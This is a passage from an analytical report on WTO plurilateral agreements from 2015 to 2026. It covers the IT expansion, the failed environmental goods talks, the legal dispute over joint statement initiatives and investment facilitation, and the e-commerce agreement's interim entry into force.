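The other participants accepted a much weaker, non-binding version, under which members would hold discussions if the participants no longer represented a critical mass, according to Inside Trade's *Countries Reach ITA Expansion Deal After Compromise On 'Critical Mass'*. Neither the July declaration nor the ministers' published statement of 16 December contains a clause suspending the duty cuts.

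China raised the issue at an unhelpful time, but it had found a real gap in the design, which the original agreement shared. Suppose participants with 90 per cent of the trade abolish their duties, and one of them, with 15 per cent, later restores its duties. The others would never have started with only 75 per cent, yet they would have to keep their markets open, even to the country that broke its promise. They could bring a WTO case, but the earlier one against the European Union over IT products had taken about two years. A suspension clause would discourage a large participant from defecting, because its exporters would soon lose duty-free access.

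Such a clause would let every large participant keep its veto for as long as the agreement lasted and threaten to leave whenever it wanted something. Coverage could also fall if trade grew faster outside the group, even if no participant broke a promise. Companies deciding where to build a factory would have to allow for the possibility that duties would return. Chochua and Iodice attribute 24 per cent of the deal's improvement in market access to lower uncertainty about future tariffs, and a suspension clause would have put some of that gain at risk.

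It would also have been awkward to combine with MFN treatment. Even if the participants had agreed to suspend the cuts, outsiders such as India would still have had rights to them under the participants' schedules, so each schedule would probably have needed its own condition.

### What counts as an environmental good?

WTO members agreed in 2001 to negotiate lower barriers to environmental goods as part of the Doha Round, but they never settled which goods qualified. Wu (2014), in *Why Developing Countries Won't Negotiate*, gives the example of a pipe, which can carry waste water or something with no environmental purpose. Members also disagreed about products that are merely cleaner than the alternatives, such as hybrid cars. By 2011 governments had suggested 408 products, and the chairman of the talks could do little more than list them.

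A smaller group had more success. In 2012 the 21 members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), which includes the United States, China and Russia, promised to cut their duties on 54 environmental goods to 5 per cent or less by the end of 2015. The goods included solar panels, wind turbines and waste incinerators.

In January 2014, at Davos, 14 participants representing 41 WTO members announced that they would use this list as the starting point for an Environmental Goods Agreement. The participants were the four large traders plus Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, Hong Kong, South Korea, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Switzerland and Taiwan. It was to be a critical-mass agreement, but the Davos statement gave no percentage for the threshold. The US Trade Representative, Michael Froman, expected about 90 per cent, as in the Information Technology Agreement.

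The 14 participants had about 86 per cent of world trade in environmental goods, so they started slightly short of this. Israel and a few others joined later. By December 2016 the group consisted of the European Union and 16 other members, according to DW's *WTO 'green goods' negotiations collapse* (2016). Any coverage figure was provisional, because adding or removing a product would change every country's share.

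### Why developing countries stayed away

Only two of the original participants, China and Costa Rica, were developing countries by the World Bank's classification. The usual explanation was that other developing countries stayed out to protect young industries, or because they objected to rich countries taking the subject out of the Doha Round. Wu thought this overestimated what they had to gain from joining. Besides China, only ten developing countries exported significant quantities of even one of the 54 products. Six belonged to APEC and could already expect lower duties in several of their main markets.

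Developing countries that exported these goods but stayed outside the talks could free ride on the participants' bargaining. Brazil was the sixth-largest exporter of certain parts for electric motors and generators, and sent 70 per cent of these exports to the United States and 15 per cent to the European Union. China, Japan and the European Union all wanted lower American duties on the same parts. Under MFN treatment, Brazil would get any reduction they won without cutting its own duties. For every product that mattered to a developing country outside the talks, Wu found at least two participants that each had more than a tenth of world exports, so an outsider rarely had to rely on a single country to bargain for it.

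India had a different reason for staying out. It sold most of its environmental goods to countries that were also staying out. For one class of boiler parts, its 15 largest customers were all developing countries, and China was the only one of them taking part. Lower duties in Europe or the United States would have done little to help these exporters.

Supporters of the talks expected developing countries to join later, as many had joined the Information Technology Agreement, but Wu doubted they would. Companies divide the production of a phone among many countries more readily than that of a wind turbine, so a poor country had less chance of joining the supply chain by abolishing duties. Consumers also wanted phones without a subsidy, while renewable energy often still cost more than conventional energy. Solar and wind power have since become much cheaper, which weakens that second point.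 In addition, most later members of the IT agreement had joined because of pressure in other negotiations. Participants in an environmental agreement could have applied similar pressure, though by 2014 fewer countries were still waiting to enter the WTO.

The absence of so many countries mattered more for the climate than for trade. Six of the 13 largest emitters of carbon dioxide were outside the talks: India, Russia, Indonesia, Mexico, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. A group could therefore cover most trade in clean technology while leaving out many of the countries that most needed to use it. The threshold measured only trade, so meeting it would not have guaranteed much environmental benefit.

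### The breakdown in Geneva

White & Case's *US and Multilateral Trade and Policy Developments* (2015) reports that governments had hoped to conclude the environmental goods agreement at Nairobi too, but were not ready. The product list kept growing and eventually reached about 300 entries. Ministers and senior officials met in Geneva in early December 2016 to try to finish the deal before President Obama left office.

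On 4 December, the last day of the meeting, China submitted its own list. The European trade commissioner, Cecilia Malmström, who chaired the talks with Froman, blamed China for the failure. She said the participants could have worked on the list if it had come earlier (Miles, 2016, *EU blames China for WTO environmental trade talks collapse*). China's commerce ministry replied that China had been flexible and that the meeting had failed because of differences on key issues.

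Malmström was not a neutral witness, because the European Union was a party to the best-known dispute. China wanted to include bicycles, which produce no emissions, but the Europeans feared that cheap imports would hurt their own manufacturers, according to *Beyond Bicycles*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter (2016) reported that China had also long wanted to add products with other uses, such as vacuums, so its general position should not have come as a surprise, though its list may have. Canada and New Zealand also disagreed with Japan and Taiwan over timber, according to Fox News (2016).

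Bicycles could sink a deal on goods with more than $1 trillion in annual trade because most of the duties on those goods were already low. In *The Critical Mass Approach to Achieve a Deal on Green Goods*, de Melo and Vijil (2014) calculated that the Davos group's average tariff was only 1.8 per cent, and found that governments had avoided proposing products on which their own duties were high. Among the participants, only China and South Korea had average duties above 4 per cent on the original 54 products. China was therefore being asked for larger cuts than most of the others, and bicycles were probably one of the few products on which Europe could offer a substantial cut in return.

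Free riding by outsiders is a weaker explanation. Outsiders had at most about 14 per cent of the trade, and the dispute in Geneva was over what the participants would give one another. The threshold made that dispute harder to settle, because the group needed China to reach about 90 per cent and so could not go ahead without it.

Donald Trump had won the US presidential election a month earlier, and negotiators believed he would withdraw from any agreement they reached, according to CSIS. Miles noted that the deal would fail without the United States because of the 90 per cent requirement. So China and the European Union were considering politically difficult concessions for an agreement that might never take effect. China had asked for protection against falling coverage in the IT deal only a year before, so it may well have had this risk in mind, though its public statement did not mention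 it.

The participants said they would try again in 2017. The Trump administration never clearly stated a position on the negotiations, according to CSIS's *Environmental Goods Agreement*, and the participants did not complete the deal.

### Winslett's explanation of the IT success

Winslett (2017), in *Critical Mass Agreements*, called the IT expansion the WTO's most successful attempt at trade liberalisation and a template for others. Winslett attributed its success to four features: it had a narrow scope and was not part of a single undertaking; many but not all WTO members took part; it dealt with tariffs, not other trade barriers; and it avoided nationalist opposition.

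The environmental talks shared most of these features. They covered one category of goods, involved forty-six members, and took place outside the Doha Round's single undertaking. Negotiators were to deal with tariffs before other barriers and services. These features may have made both negotiations possible, but they can't explain why only one succeeded.

| | IT expansion | Environmental goods |
|---|---|---|
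| Products | About 357 in 2012, reduced to 201 | 54 in 2014, expanded to about 300 |
| Annual trade | $1.3 trillion | More than $1 trillion |
| Participants | 24, representing 53 WTO members | 17, representing 46 WTO members |
| Participants' share of the trade | About 90% | About 86% at the start |
| Last-minute dispute | China's timetable and suspension clause | China's product list |
| Outcome | Agreed in December 2015 | Broke down in December 2016 |

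Nationalist opposition is a better candidate. CSIS reports that American officials were reluctant to sign a deal that people would see as helping China, and Trump's election made this problem much worse. Malmström said bicycles had become "totemic" for China. But the IT talks also involved national pride and protected industries, and in November 2013 a critic could easily have predicted their failure on the same grounds. This kind of opposition is hard to measure except by whether a deal survived it.

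The IT negotiators narrowed their scope by dropping disputed products until they had a list everyone could accept. The environmental negotiators moved in the opposite direction, and had no agreed definition to help them refuse a product. China could reasonably argue, for example, that bicycles were good for the environment, whereas they plainly would not have counted as IT products.

Timing probably mattered at least as much. After the IT talks broke down twice in 2013, the same American and Chinese presidents had two years to repair them. The environmental talks reached their crisis six weeks before a change of government in Washington. China, as the largest exporter of IT products, also had more at stake in the IT deal. Two negotiations are too few to show how much each difference contributed. Still, a coverage threshold evidently does not produce agreement by itself, and the countries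 needed to meet it have to want the deal enough to settle their disagreements.

### Calls for a third IT list

The 2015 declaration required the parties to meet by January 2018 to consider adding more products. They have not yet agreed a list for a further expansion, which the industry calls ITA3. In *Delivering on digital trade at MC14* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, the European digital industry's trade association, urged governments to form a coalition for ITA3 at the WTO's ministerial conference that March. It wanted the new list to cover emerging technologies, and it wanted more governments to join the existing agreements.

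The association could point to recent growth in exports of the products in the 2015 expansion, which reached $2.5 trillion in 2022 after growing by an average of 4.6 per cent a year. (The $2.5 trillion figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier $1.3 trillion, which excludes trade within the European Union and re-exports from Hong Kong.) But in May 2025 the participants endorsed only a programme of discussions on attracting new members and on what the agreements could do for AI and e-commerce. When the association made its appeal ten months later, governments had not opened negotiations on a new product list.

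## Joint Statement Initiatives and the dispute over their legal place, 2017–2026

A year after the environmental goods talks collapsed, groups of WTO members moved from negotiating tariffs to negotiating rules. At the ministerial conference in Buenos Aires in December 2017, they issued joint statements on electronic commerce, the domestic regulation of services, investment facilitation and small businesses. Any member could join these Joint Statement Initiatives, but the full membership had not agreed to negotiate on the subjects.

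The groups had little hope of a mandate from all members. In Nairobi two years earlier, ministers had recorded that some members wanted to negotiate on new subjects and others did not, and that launching multilateral negotiations on them would need everyone's agreement. Many developing countries wanted to settle the older Doha Round business first, especially farm trade. *“Joint Statement Initiatives” and Progress in the WTO System* (2021), a commentary from the University of Adelaide, says that all significant trade rule-making of the previous twenty years took place outside the WTO. That is an exaggeration, since the Trade Facilitation Agreement and the IT expansion were both WTO deals, but it explains the supporters' impatience.

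Singh and Agarwal (2026) counted seven initiatives by March 2026 in *Multilateralism Served à la Carte*, a policy brief for the Indian think tank RIS. The three newer ones deal with plastic pollution, environmental sustainability and fossil fuel subsidies. Only the talks on services, investment and e-commerce have produced a finished set of rules. India belongs to none of the seven, while the United States takes part in four, which do not include investment or e-commerce.

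### Why rules are harder to adopt than tariffs

When a group abolishes duties on computers, each participant sets the duty to zero in its own goods schedule, and the WTO's general rules do not change. Even India and South Africa, the main opponents of the initiatives, accept this. Their 2021 paper at the centre of the dispute, *The Legal Status of 'Joint Statement Initiatives' and Their Negotiated Outcomes*, describes the Information Technology Agreement as a lawful change to schedules.

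Suppose a group of WTO members promises to publish every permit a foreign investor needs. A goods schedule lists maximum duties on products, so it has no obvious place for a promise about permits for factories and mines. The group can write a separate agreement, but it becomes WTO law only if it is added to Annex 4, which requires every member's consent.

Services are an exception. Article XVIII of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) lets members negotiate additional commitments on matters such as qualifications, standards and licensing, and write them into their schedules. A group can therefore adopt common rules if each participant adds the same text to its schedule.

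| What the group agrees | Where it goes | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tariffs | Participants' goods schedules | No general veto, but members can object before certification |
| Rules on licensing services | Participants' services schedules | No general veto, but members can object before certification |
| A separate agreement | Annex 4 | Any member |
| A treaty outside the WTO | Not part of WTO law | Only the participants |

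### Services: rules added to schedules

An engineer usually needs a licence to work abroad, and a slow or secretive licensing office can keep foreigners out as effectively as a ban. Participants in the services initiative finished its rules in December 2021. The rules require authorities, for example, to publish their requirements and charge reasonable fees. Singh and Agarwal list 72 participants, including the United States, the European Union, China and Japan. The rules benefit suppliers from every WTO member, including India.

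The participants accounted for more than 90 per cent of world services trade by the WTO's count, so there were few large free riders. They reached this coverage without making it a condition for starting, much as governments had done in the telecommunications and finance deals of 1997.

India and South Africa had attacked the plan before the text was complete. The GATS gives the task of writing such rules to the Council for Trade in Services. The whole membership had set up a working party to do it in 1999, and that mandate was still in force. In accountancy, where members did finish a set of rules in 1998, they had decided by consensus how those rules would become legally binding.

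India and South Africa also objected to the initiative's wording. The GATS refers to objective and transparent criteria, such as competence. The initiative's draft added that authorities could decide how much weight to give each criterion. The two governments thought this would in effect amend the GATS for some members without following the amendment procedure.

The participants' best answer is Article XVIII, which mentions licensing and does not require a prior mandate. Members can use it only to add commitments, so a participant that relied on the looser wording would still have to meet its existing GATS obligations to other members. This seems the better reading, but no WTO panel has ruled on it. India and South Africa objected when participants submitted their new schedules, the two sides settled the objections, and the commitments began to take effect in February 2024. By March 2026,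 certification was complete for 55 members.

### Investment: 131 supporters and one objection

Under the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement, governments would make their investment rules easy to find, simplify their administrative procedures and cooperate with investors. The agreement does not open any industry to foreign companies, protect them against expropriation or let them sue governments before international tribunals, as Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal explain in SMN News' *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*.

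The agreement has 131 supporters, or 79 per cent of the WTO's members. Of these, 94 are developing economies, including 29 of the least developed. The supporters have asked twelve times to add it to Annex 4, beginning at the Abu Dhabi ministerial conference in February 2024, without success, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026). Peter Ungphakorn, a former WTO official, writes the blog.

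The opposition shrank over those two years. South Africa and Türkiye withdrew their objections, which left India alone at the Yaoundé conference in March 2026. *MC14 in Yaoundé* (Junio, 2026), written for the World Economic Forum, reports that 165 of the 166 members favoured adding the agreement. According to Lokmat Times' *India refuses to back IFD Agreement at WTO MC14*, India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, wrote that India had shown "the courage to stand alone" and that the agreement risked eroding the WTO's functional limits and founding principles.

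India would probably lose little if the others went ahead. It would have no obligations, and its investors could also read any permit rules that participating governments put online. Sauvant and Aggarwal note that India has already made many of the same reforms. India objects mainly to the precedent. If this agreement enters Annex 4 without a mandate, later groups will expect the same for subjects on which India has more to lose.

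A coverage threshold would not have helped the supporters, because under the Annex 4 rule every outsider is pivotal, however small.

### The legal argument, point by point

India and South Africa mainly argue that a new rule needs the membership's consent even if its benefits go to everyone. They were answering a 2018 Canadian proposal for "open agreements", which would give their benefits to all members once they reached a critical mass and would not need everyone's approval. Article X:9 makes no exception for agreements that benefit all members, so the two governments are right on this point about any agreement that has to be added to Annex 4.

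The European Union's envoy replied in May 2021 that the initiatives' legal form should be secondary to their benefits, according to *JSIs lack legal status, fragments WTO* (Kanth, 2021). The report appeared in a news service of the Third World Network, which opposes the initiatives. The envoy's argument may be a good reason for members to consent, but it doesn't show that supporters can proceed without their consent.

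The supporters have a better case that they needed no permission to begin. India (2021) told the WTO's General Council that it did not question members' right to meet and discuss any issue. It objected to turning discussions into negotiations and then bringing the results into the WTO. Under Article III:2 of the Marrakesh Agreement, the WTO may provide a forum for negotiations on new subjects "as may be decided by the Ministerial Conference", and no conference had made such a decision.

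Supporters answer that Article X:9 requires consensus only at the end, when a group asks to add its agreement to Annex 4. The wording favours them, because the request must come from members that are already parties to a trade agreement, so the negotiations must take place before the full membership decides anything. Opponents can still object to the use of WTO staff and meeting rooms for such negotiations, but that is a much smaller complaint.

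Both sides claim the 1997 telecommunications deal as a precedent. Many governments wrote a common set of regulatory principles, the Reference Paper, into their services schedules alongside their market-opening commitments. Supporters cite this as proof that a group can adopt rules through schedules. India and South Africa respond that all members had agreed in the Uruguay Round to hold those talks and to put the results into schedules. This is a real difference, although Article XVIII would have allowed such commitments without that agreement.

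Opponents of the investment agreement also cite the General Council's decision in August 2004 that no work towards negotiations on investment would take place in the WTO during the Doha Round, which members have never formally concluded. The Third World Network reported that India repeated this argument in December 2025. Supporters can reply that members have not agreed since Nairobi on whether the round continues, and that the agreement excludes investor protection and market access. India and South Africa also doubt that investment as such belongs in a trade organisation.

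Finally, the two governments warn that the initiatives would lead groups of WTO members to pick the subjects they like and leave behind hard ones such as agriculture. A country with few negotiators would then have to choose between joining talks on other countries' priorities and letting others write the rules. In July 2021, India compared the initiatives with the Tokyo Round codes, which had made it hard to tell what each country owed to which others (India, 2021).

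Singh and Agarwal quote the European Union's answer that groups will write the rules outside the WTO if they can't bring them in. India and South Africa had named this as one of the supporters' four options. The other three were to win over the whole membership, enter Annex 4 by consensus, or change the amendment rules. In practice, all three require the opponents' consent. The e-commerce group has chosen to proceed outside Annex 4 for now.

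### Kelsey's critique and the defence of open agreements

Jane Kelsey, a New Zealand law professor, developed the case against the initiatives in a 2022 article in the *Journal of International Economic Law*. Singh and Agarwal cite her for the claim that every plurilateral deal concluded at the WTO so far was launched with the membership's approval. On this view, the Buenos Aires groups broke with practice as well as the treaty.

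The Information Technology Agreement fits that claim poorly, because its participants had already negotiated it when ministers welcomed it in their Singapore declaration of December 1996. If approval at the end is enough, the investment group's position is much closer to past practice than Kelsey allows, though the group still needs India's vote.

Bernard Hoekman and the legal scholar Charles Sabel defended "open plurilateral agreements", agreements on regulation that any country can join later, in a 2019 article in *Global Policy*. Governments that bargain over tariffs usually know what they want from each other, but regulators often share a problem without yet knowing which rule will solve it. A willing group can try one rule, compare results and revise it. A negotiation in which every member must accept one large package is badly suited to this.

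Free riding is also less of a problem for the investment agreement than for tariff agreements, since a country that speeds up its own permits gains even if nobody else does. That helps explain why so many governments support the agreement without demanding that a set share of the world take part. The argument is weaker when a rule burdens a country mainly for other countries' benefit.

Countries that join later accept a text they had no part in writing, so openness to latecomers does not fully answer Kelsey's side. This was a serious risk in talks that a few rich countries dominated. The objection is less convincing for the investment agreement, where developing economies make up more than two thirds of the supporters.

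### India's principles and the opposition that remains

On 16 September 2026, India circulated "guiding principles" for developing safeguards on plurilateral agreements, a move it had hinted at in Yaoundé. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) notes that India's paper followed a New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of eleven emerging economies that includes China and Brazil. In the summit's declaration, members said it was important to "identify appropriate pathways for plurilateral initiatives into the WTO legal framework". China, a leading supporter of the investment agreement, had also discussed the matter separately with India.

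*India's WTO Paradox* (Mehta, 2026), a newspaper column critical of India's policy, says the principles call for openness, respect for MFN treatment, protection of the WTO's resources and safeguards for members that stay out. The existing initiatives could probably satisfy much of that. But India left members to negotiate the actual safeguards, and experts disagree about whether it has softened its position or only its tone. It is also unclear whether India would let the investment agreement into the WTO before members agree on a full package of reforms.

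Safeguards can also become obstacles. In the RIS brief, Singh and Agarwal suggest that the whole membership must approve the launch of any plurilateral negotiation, the addition of its result to Annex 4, and later changes to the agreement. A group would then face three possible vetoes, where the Marrakesh Agreement clearly provides for one. The proposals are Singh and Agarwal's, not the Indian government's, but they show why supporters want to see the details of any safeguards.

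India is less isolated on the general question than it was on investment. On 16 October the African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) group, which has 64 WTO members, circulated a paper insisting that plurilateral agreements must fall within the WTO's mandate. The group also denies that the treaty prescribes such agreements as a fallback when the full membership can't agree. Ungphakorn remarked that India could have written much of the paper.

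Yet 40 of those 64 members support the investment agreement. Ungphakorn sees this as inconsistent, and it may only reflect poor coordination. But a small country can reasonably support one agreement and still fear giving groups a general right to make more, since consensus gives it influence that its trade does not. *MC14 in Yaoundé* (Naidu, 2026) reports that the ACP and African groups treat any change to consensus as a red line. The African Group also rejects weighting decisions by market share. This differs from a coverage threshold, which determines when willing participants become bound, but both give large traders more say.

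### The American and European challenge to MFN treatment

The United States and the European Union want to unblock plurilateral agreements and have questioned MFN treatment. In a December 2025 paper, the United States said MFN treatment suited an era when economies were expected to converge but is unsuitable now. It said plurilateral agreements might be the WTO's only viable future as a negotiating forum, and wanted to limit their benefits to the members that accept them. At the General Council in October 2026, it again named MFN reform as a priority, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

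The European Union's *EU Submission on WTO Reform*, from January 2026, is more cautious. It asks members to reflect on how MFN treatment relates to reciprocity and to each member's openness. It also says that one or a few outsiders should not be able to block a plurilateral agreement, particularly one that benefits everybody. But it asks members to consider closed agreements too, so the EU has not committed to either model.

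These proposals would weaken the case for coverage thresholds in trade. If the participants in the 2015 IT expansion could charge India higher duties until it made similar cuts, free riding would largely disappear, so such a group could start with fewer members. But countries too small to bargain for good terms would lose their main protection.

Goyal made that last argument at a meeting of G20 trade ministers in Milwaukee on 2 October. According to webindia123's *India cannot support making MFN conditional on obligations* (2026), he said that MFN treatment gives the smallest trader the same terms as the largest, and that India could not support making it conditional on obligations that only some members had chosen. A formal change to the main MFN clauses is unlikely because every member would have to accept it.

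### The reform talks at the end of 2026

WTO members have treated reform of the organization as a common priority since June 2022. According to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), they have since reported convergence only on improving developing countries' access to dispute settlement, and differences remain even there. The Yaoundé conference ended without a work plan for reform. In June 2026 the General Council's chair appointed ambassadors to lead discussions on decision-making (including plurilateral agreements), foundational issues such as MFN treatment, development, and unfair competition.

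Katsuro Nagai of Japan, who leads the discussions on decision-making, reported in August that no member questions consensus itself. Members have presented several procedures for adding agreements to Annex 4, but they disagree about ideas such as requiring a country to explain its objection in writing or show that it would suffer material harm. Nagai stressed that the talks were a discussion, not a negotiation (Kanth, 2026, *Decision-making track grapples with key issues, plurilateral tensions*). A harm test would matter a great deal in the investment case, because India objects on principle and would find it hard to show injury.

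In October members discussed papers from India, China and the United Kingdom on flexibility and plurilateral agreements, according to the WTO (2026). One expert called the ambassadors' reports that month "soul destroying reading" (Trade β Blog, *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement*, 2026). Small delegations complained that they had too many meetings to attend.

The WTO's regular negotiations, on subjects such as farming and fisheries, are doing little better. On 30 November the director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, told members that none of these negotiations had returned to substantive bargaining, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). Members planned another session on reform for 9 December, and their ministers are not due to meet again until 2028.

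## The Agreement on Electronic Commerce, 2019–2026

While WTO members argued about reform, the e-commerce group decided to bring its agreement into force as a separate treaty.

### A text without data flows or the United States

The group began with 71 WTO members in Buenos Aires in December 2017. Formal negotiations followed in January 2019, when 76 members met in Davos, according to *Digital trade and the WTO state of play ahead of MC14* (2025), a presentation from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. Australia, Japan and Singapore led the talks, and the United States, the European Union and China took part. By July 2024 the group had 91 members.

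The most ambitious proposals concerned data. The United States wanted governments to promise not to block cross-border data transfers, require companies to keep data on local servers, or demand the source code of their software. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for these proposals. It was considering stricter rules for large technology companies at home and did not want a trade agreement to prevent them. Japan and others still wanted rules on data flows, but they had much less chance of getting them without American support.

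The negotiators left the subject out. The three governments leading the talks said participants would discuss the missing issues in future negotiations, according to *WTO Joint Initiative on e-commerce close to finalising negotiations*, an article from the internet policy news service Digital Watch. The finished agreement also lets each party restrict data transfers to protect privacy, as long as its law gives companies some general way to transfer data.

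The group published its text on 26 July 2024, and the United States did not endorse it. The University of Adelaide's *The New Agreement on Electronic Commerce updates The World Trade Organisation Rulebook* (2024) attributes this to consultations and elections in a handful of countries, including Indonesia. The American ambassador, however, said at the time that the text itself fell short, including in its exception for essential security. Article 23 simply carries over the security exceptions in existing WTO agreements. The United States maintains that each government decides for itself when those exceptions apply, but WTO panels rejected that view in 2022.

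Brazil and Türkiye did not endorse the text either. The 91 negotiating members accounted for over 90 per cent of global trade, according to Maciel's *The WTO Joint Initiative stabilised ‘Agreement on Electronic commerce’*. The members now planning to apply the agreement account for about 70 per cent, and the absence of the United States probably explains around half of the difference.

In December 2024, 71 members sent the text to the whole membership and asked to add it to Annex 4. The General Council could not reach consensus in February 2025 or when the group tried again in December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2026).

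### The Yaoundé declaration

On 28 March 2026, during the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, the group declared that it would apply the agreement under interim arrangements. The declaration did not need the other ministers' approval. A senior diplomat told Reuters that the move came from mounting frustration with the members that had blocked the agreement (*WTO advances world's first digital trade rules despite opposition*). The participants still want the agreement added to Annex 4, and the interim arrangements will lapse if they succeed.

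Australia, Japan and Singapore put the group at 66 members in their joint press release, DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), while the European Commission gives 67 for the same declaration. The difference almost certainly comes from how they count the European Union. The declaration names the EU and 39 other members. Adding the EU's 27 member states to those 39 gives 66, and also counting the EU, which is a WTO member in its own right, gives 67.

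A larger group supports the text, but not all of its members have committed to the interim arrangements. eTrade for all put this group at 72 before the conference, and the WTO put it at 73 in June. The extra member is probably the EU again, because the larger group exceeds the smaller by six under either counting method.

| Group | EU counted as 27 | EU counted as 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Members that support the text | 72 | 73 |
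| Members that issued the Yaoundé declaration | 66 | 67 |
| The same declaration without the EU | 39 | 39 |

Chile, one of the six, said in June that it would soon join the interim arrangements. The turnout in Yaoundé was a little disappointing for the organisers, since at least 70 of the 72 supporters were expected to sign, according to Digital Watch's *E-commerce agreement expected to move forward on an interim basis*.

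The press release also cites two estimates from research by the WTO and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In the first, the world loses $159 billion of potential trade, or roughly half a per cent of world trade, each year the agreement is not implemented. In the second, the agreement adds $8.7 trillion to world GDP by 2040 if every WTO member applies it. The second figure seems high for an agreement that leaves out data flows and often commits governments only to try.

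### The global ban on digital duties lapses

In the same week, WTO members let a much older promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded films, music and software, expire. The promise had been in place since 1998, with one interruption. It was always temporary, and ministers usually renewed it for about two years at a time. eTrade for all reported that the latest extension ran until the Yaoundé conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first.

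The United States went to Yaoundé demanding a permanent ban. After strong opposition, it offered to accept four more years, which Brazil and Türkiye also opposed. Türkiye later gave way, but Brazil insisted on the usual two years, according to *WTO: US & allies revive plurilateral E-com moratorium amid deadlock* (Kanth, 2026), which relies heavily on unnamed diplomats. Brazil and the United States were both willing to extend the ban, but it lapsed because there was no consensus on how long the extension should be.

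The ban had lapsed once before, at the Seattle conference in 1999, and ministers restored it two years later in Doha. Digital Watch's *The WTO Joint Initiative on e-commerce* points out that the new lapse imposes no duties by itself. Each government is now free to introduce them unless another trade agreement forbids it. Some developing countries want that freedom because they used to collect duty on films and software that arrived on discs.

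After the General Council failed to revive the ban in early May, the United States and some other members promised not to charge such duties on one another. The promise took effect on 8 May, and by September it had 25 sponsors, counting the EU as one. Sixteen of them had also signed the Yaoundé declaration. China had signed the declaration but did not sponsor the promise. The wider ban had still not been revived after the General Council's October meeting, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

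The lapse of the global ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions makes the E-Commerce Agreement more valuable to its parties. Article 11 bans these duties between parties, which added little except permanence while the global ban was in force. Now it would protect a software company based in one party when it sells in the others, and competitors based elsewhere may lack that protection. Parties can still apply ordinary taxes, such as a sales tax on streaming, and they must review Article 11's ban in the agreement's fifth year.

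However, a party might run into legal difficulty if it charged duties only on outsiders. The agreement is not in Annex 4, and Article 3.2 preserves the parties' existing WTO obligations, so they must still follow the MFN rule. If Japan charged duty on a film downloaded from India but not on one from Singapore, India could argue that Japan was breaking that rule. It is hard to predict who would win, because WTO members have never settled whether a download is a good or a service.

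### What the parties owe one another

The agreement's firmest rules require things that many governments already do. Parties must put customs forms online, accept them electronically in most cases, outlaw deceptive online selling, limit spam and have some law protecting personal data. Other articles only require a party to "endeavour" to do things such as let traders submit all their import and export documents electronically through a single entry point. Developing countries can choose which provisions they need more time to apply. They get up to five years for these, and can extend this by two. No party can bring a case against a least-developed country during that country's first seven years in the agreement.

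Article 3.1 confirms that the agreement creates neither obligations nor rights for WTO members that have not accepted it. India has not accepted it, so India has no right under the agreement to demand that China accept electronic customs forms, and no obligation to accept them from China.

A party can leave the agreement easily. Under Article 33, it can withdraw by writing to the WTO's director-general, and its obligations end 60 days later. A company that relied on that party's promise not to charge digital duties could then lose that protection. The agreement has no clause that ends it if the membership falls below 45, and under general treaty law a treaty does not end merely because too many parties leave. The 45-party threshold therefore matters only for bringing the agreement into force, as does the 90 per cent condition in the Information Technology Agreement.

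Article 34 lets a party refuse to apply the agreement to another party, but only when one of them joins. If the United States joined later and China refused to apply the agreement to it, both would be parties and both their acceptances would count, but neither would owe the other anything under the agreement. A government can't use Article 34 to stop applying the agreement to an existing partner during a later dispute.

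Article 27 sends disputes to the WTO's dispute settlement system, but that system handles only agreements that are part of WTO law. The participants therefore copied the WTO's dispute rules into an annex to their treaty and gave the role of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body to a committee of the parties, according to the text the WTO circulated.

A panel would hear each case first. The loser could appeal only to three arbitrators, who would normally rule within 90 days and whose decision would be final. The arbitrators would come from a pool that some members have already created to hear ordinary WTO appeals while the Appellate Body has no judges. The loser therefore could not block a ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, as is still possible under the procurement agreement.

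The penalties may be weaker than in a normal WTO dispute. When a government ignores a ruling, the winner can usually suspend some of the benefits it has promised that government, for example by raising tariffs on its goods. The annex replaces references to WTO agreements in the dispute rules with references to the E-Commerce Agreement, so a winner could probably withdraw only benefits under this agreement, such as freedom from digital duties.

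### Counting to 45

Under Article 29, the agreement takes effect 30 days after the 45th acceptance, regardless of how much trade the accepting members account for. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, so eighteen others can complete the total, and these could be as small as Cabo Verde, the Gambia, Liechtenstein and Montenegro.

This way of counting also makes it very difficult to bring the agreement into force without the EU. If China, Japan, South Korea, Canada, the United Kingdom and the 34 other non-EU participants all accepted, the count would reach only 39. Adding Chile and the other five supporters of the text would bring it to exactly the 45 needed. Any WTO member may accept the agreement, so an outsider could make up a shortfall, but the EU still has something close to a veto because it has 27 member states, regardless of how much they trade.

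The agreement has no coverage threshold, so the University of Adelaide's description of the more than 80 participants in 2024 as a "critical mass" is true only in the loose sense of a large group.

The count threshold allowed the agreement to survive the loss of the United States. If the group had set a threshold of 90 per cent of total trade, the United States' refusal in 2024 would have stopped the agreement. The environmental goods talks ran the same risk in 2016.

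The agreement can work without a coverage threshold because its members lose little to free riders. A country gains from accepting electronic contracts whatever others do, just as it gains from issuing investment permits faster. The duty ban is different because a government may give up revenue in return for the same treatment abroad, but it owes the ban only to other parties. A count of 45 still means that a reasonable number of governments will follow the same rules, which helps companies that trade with many countries.

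### What outsiders get anyway

Rules other than those on electronic signatures also help people in countries that have not joined. If New Zealand's customs service puts its forms online, for example, an Indian exporter can download them too.

| Provision | Who benefits in practice |
|---|---|
| Electronic customs forms | Anyone shipping goods to or from the party |
| Rules against deceptive selling and spam | Consumers, including those buying from countries outside the agreement |
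| Personal data law | Users of online commerce; parties must try to avoid discriminating between people |
| Publication of rules on digital trade | Everyone |
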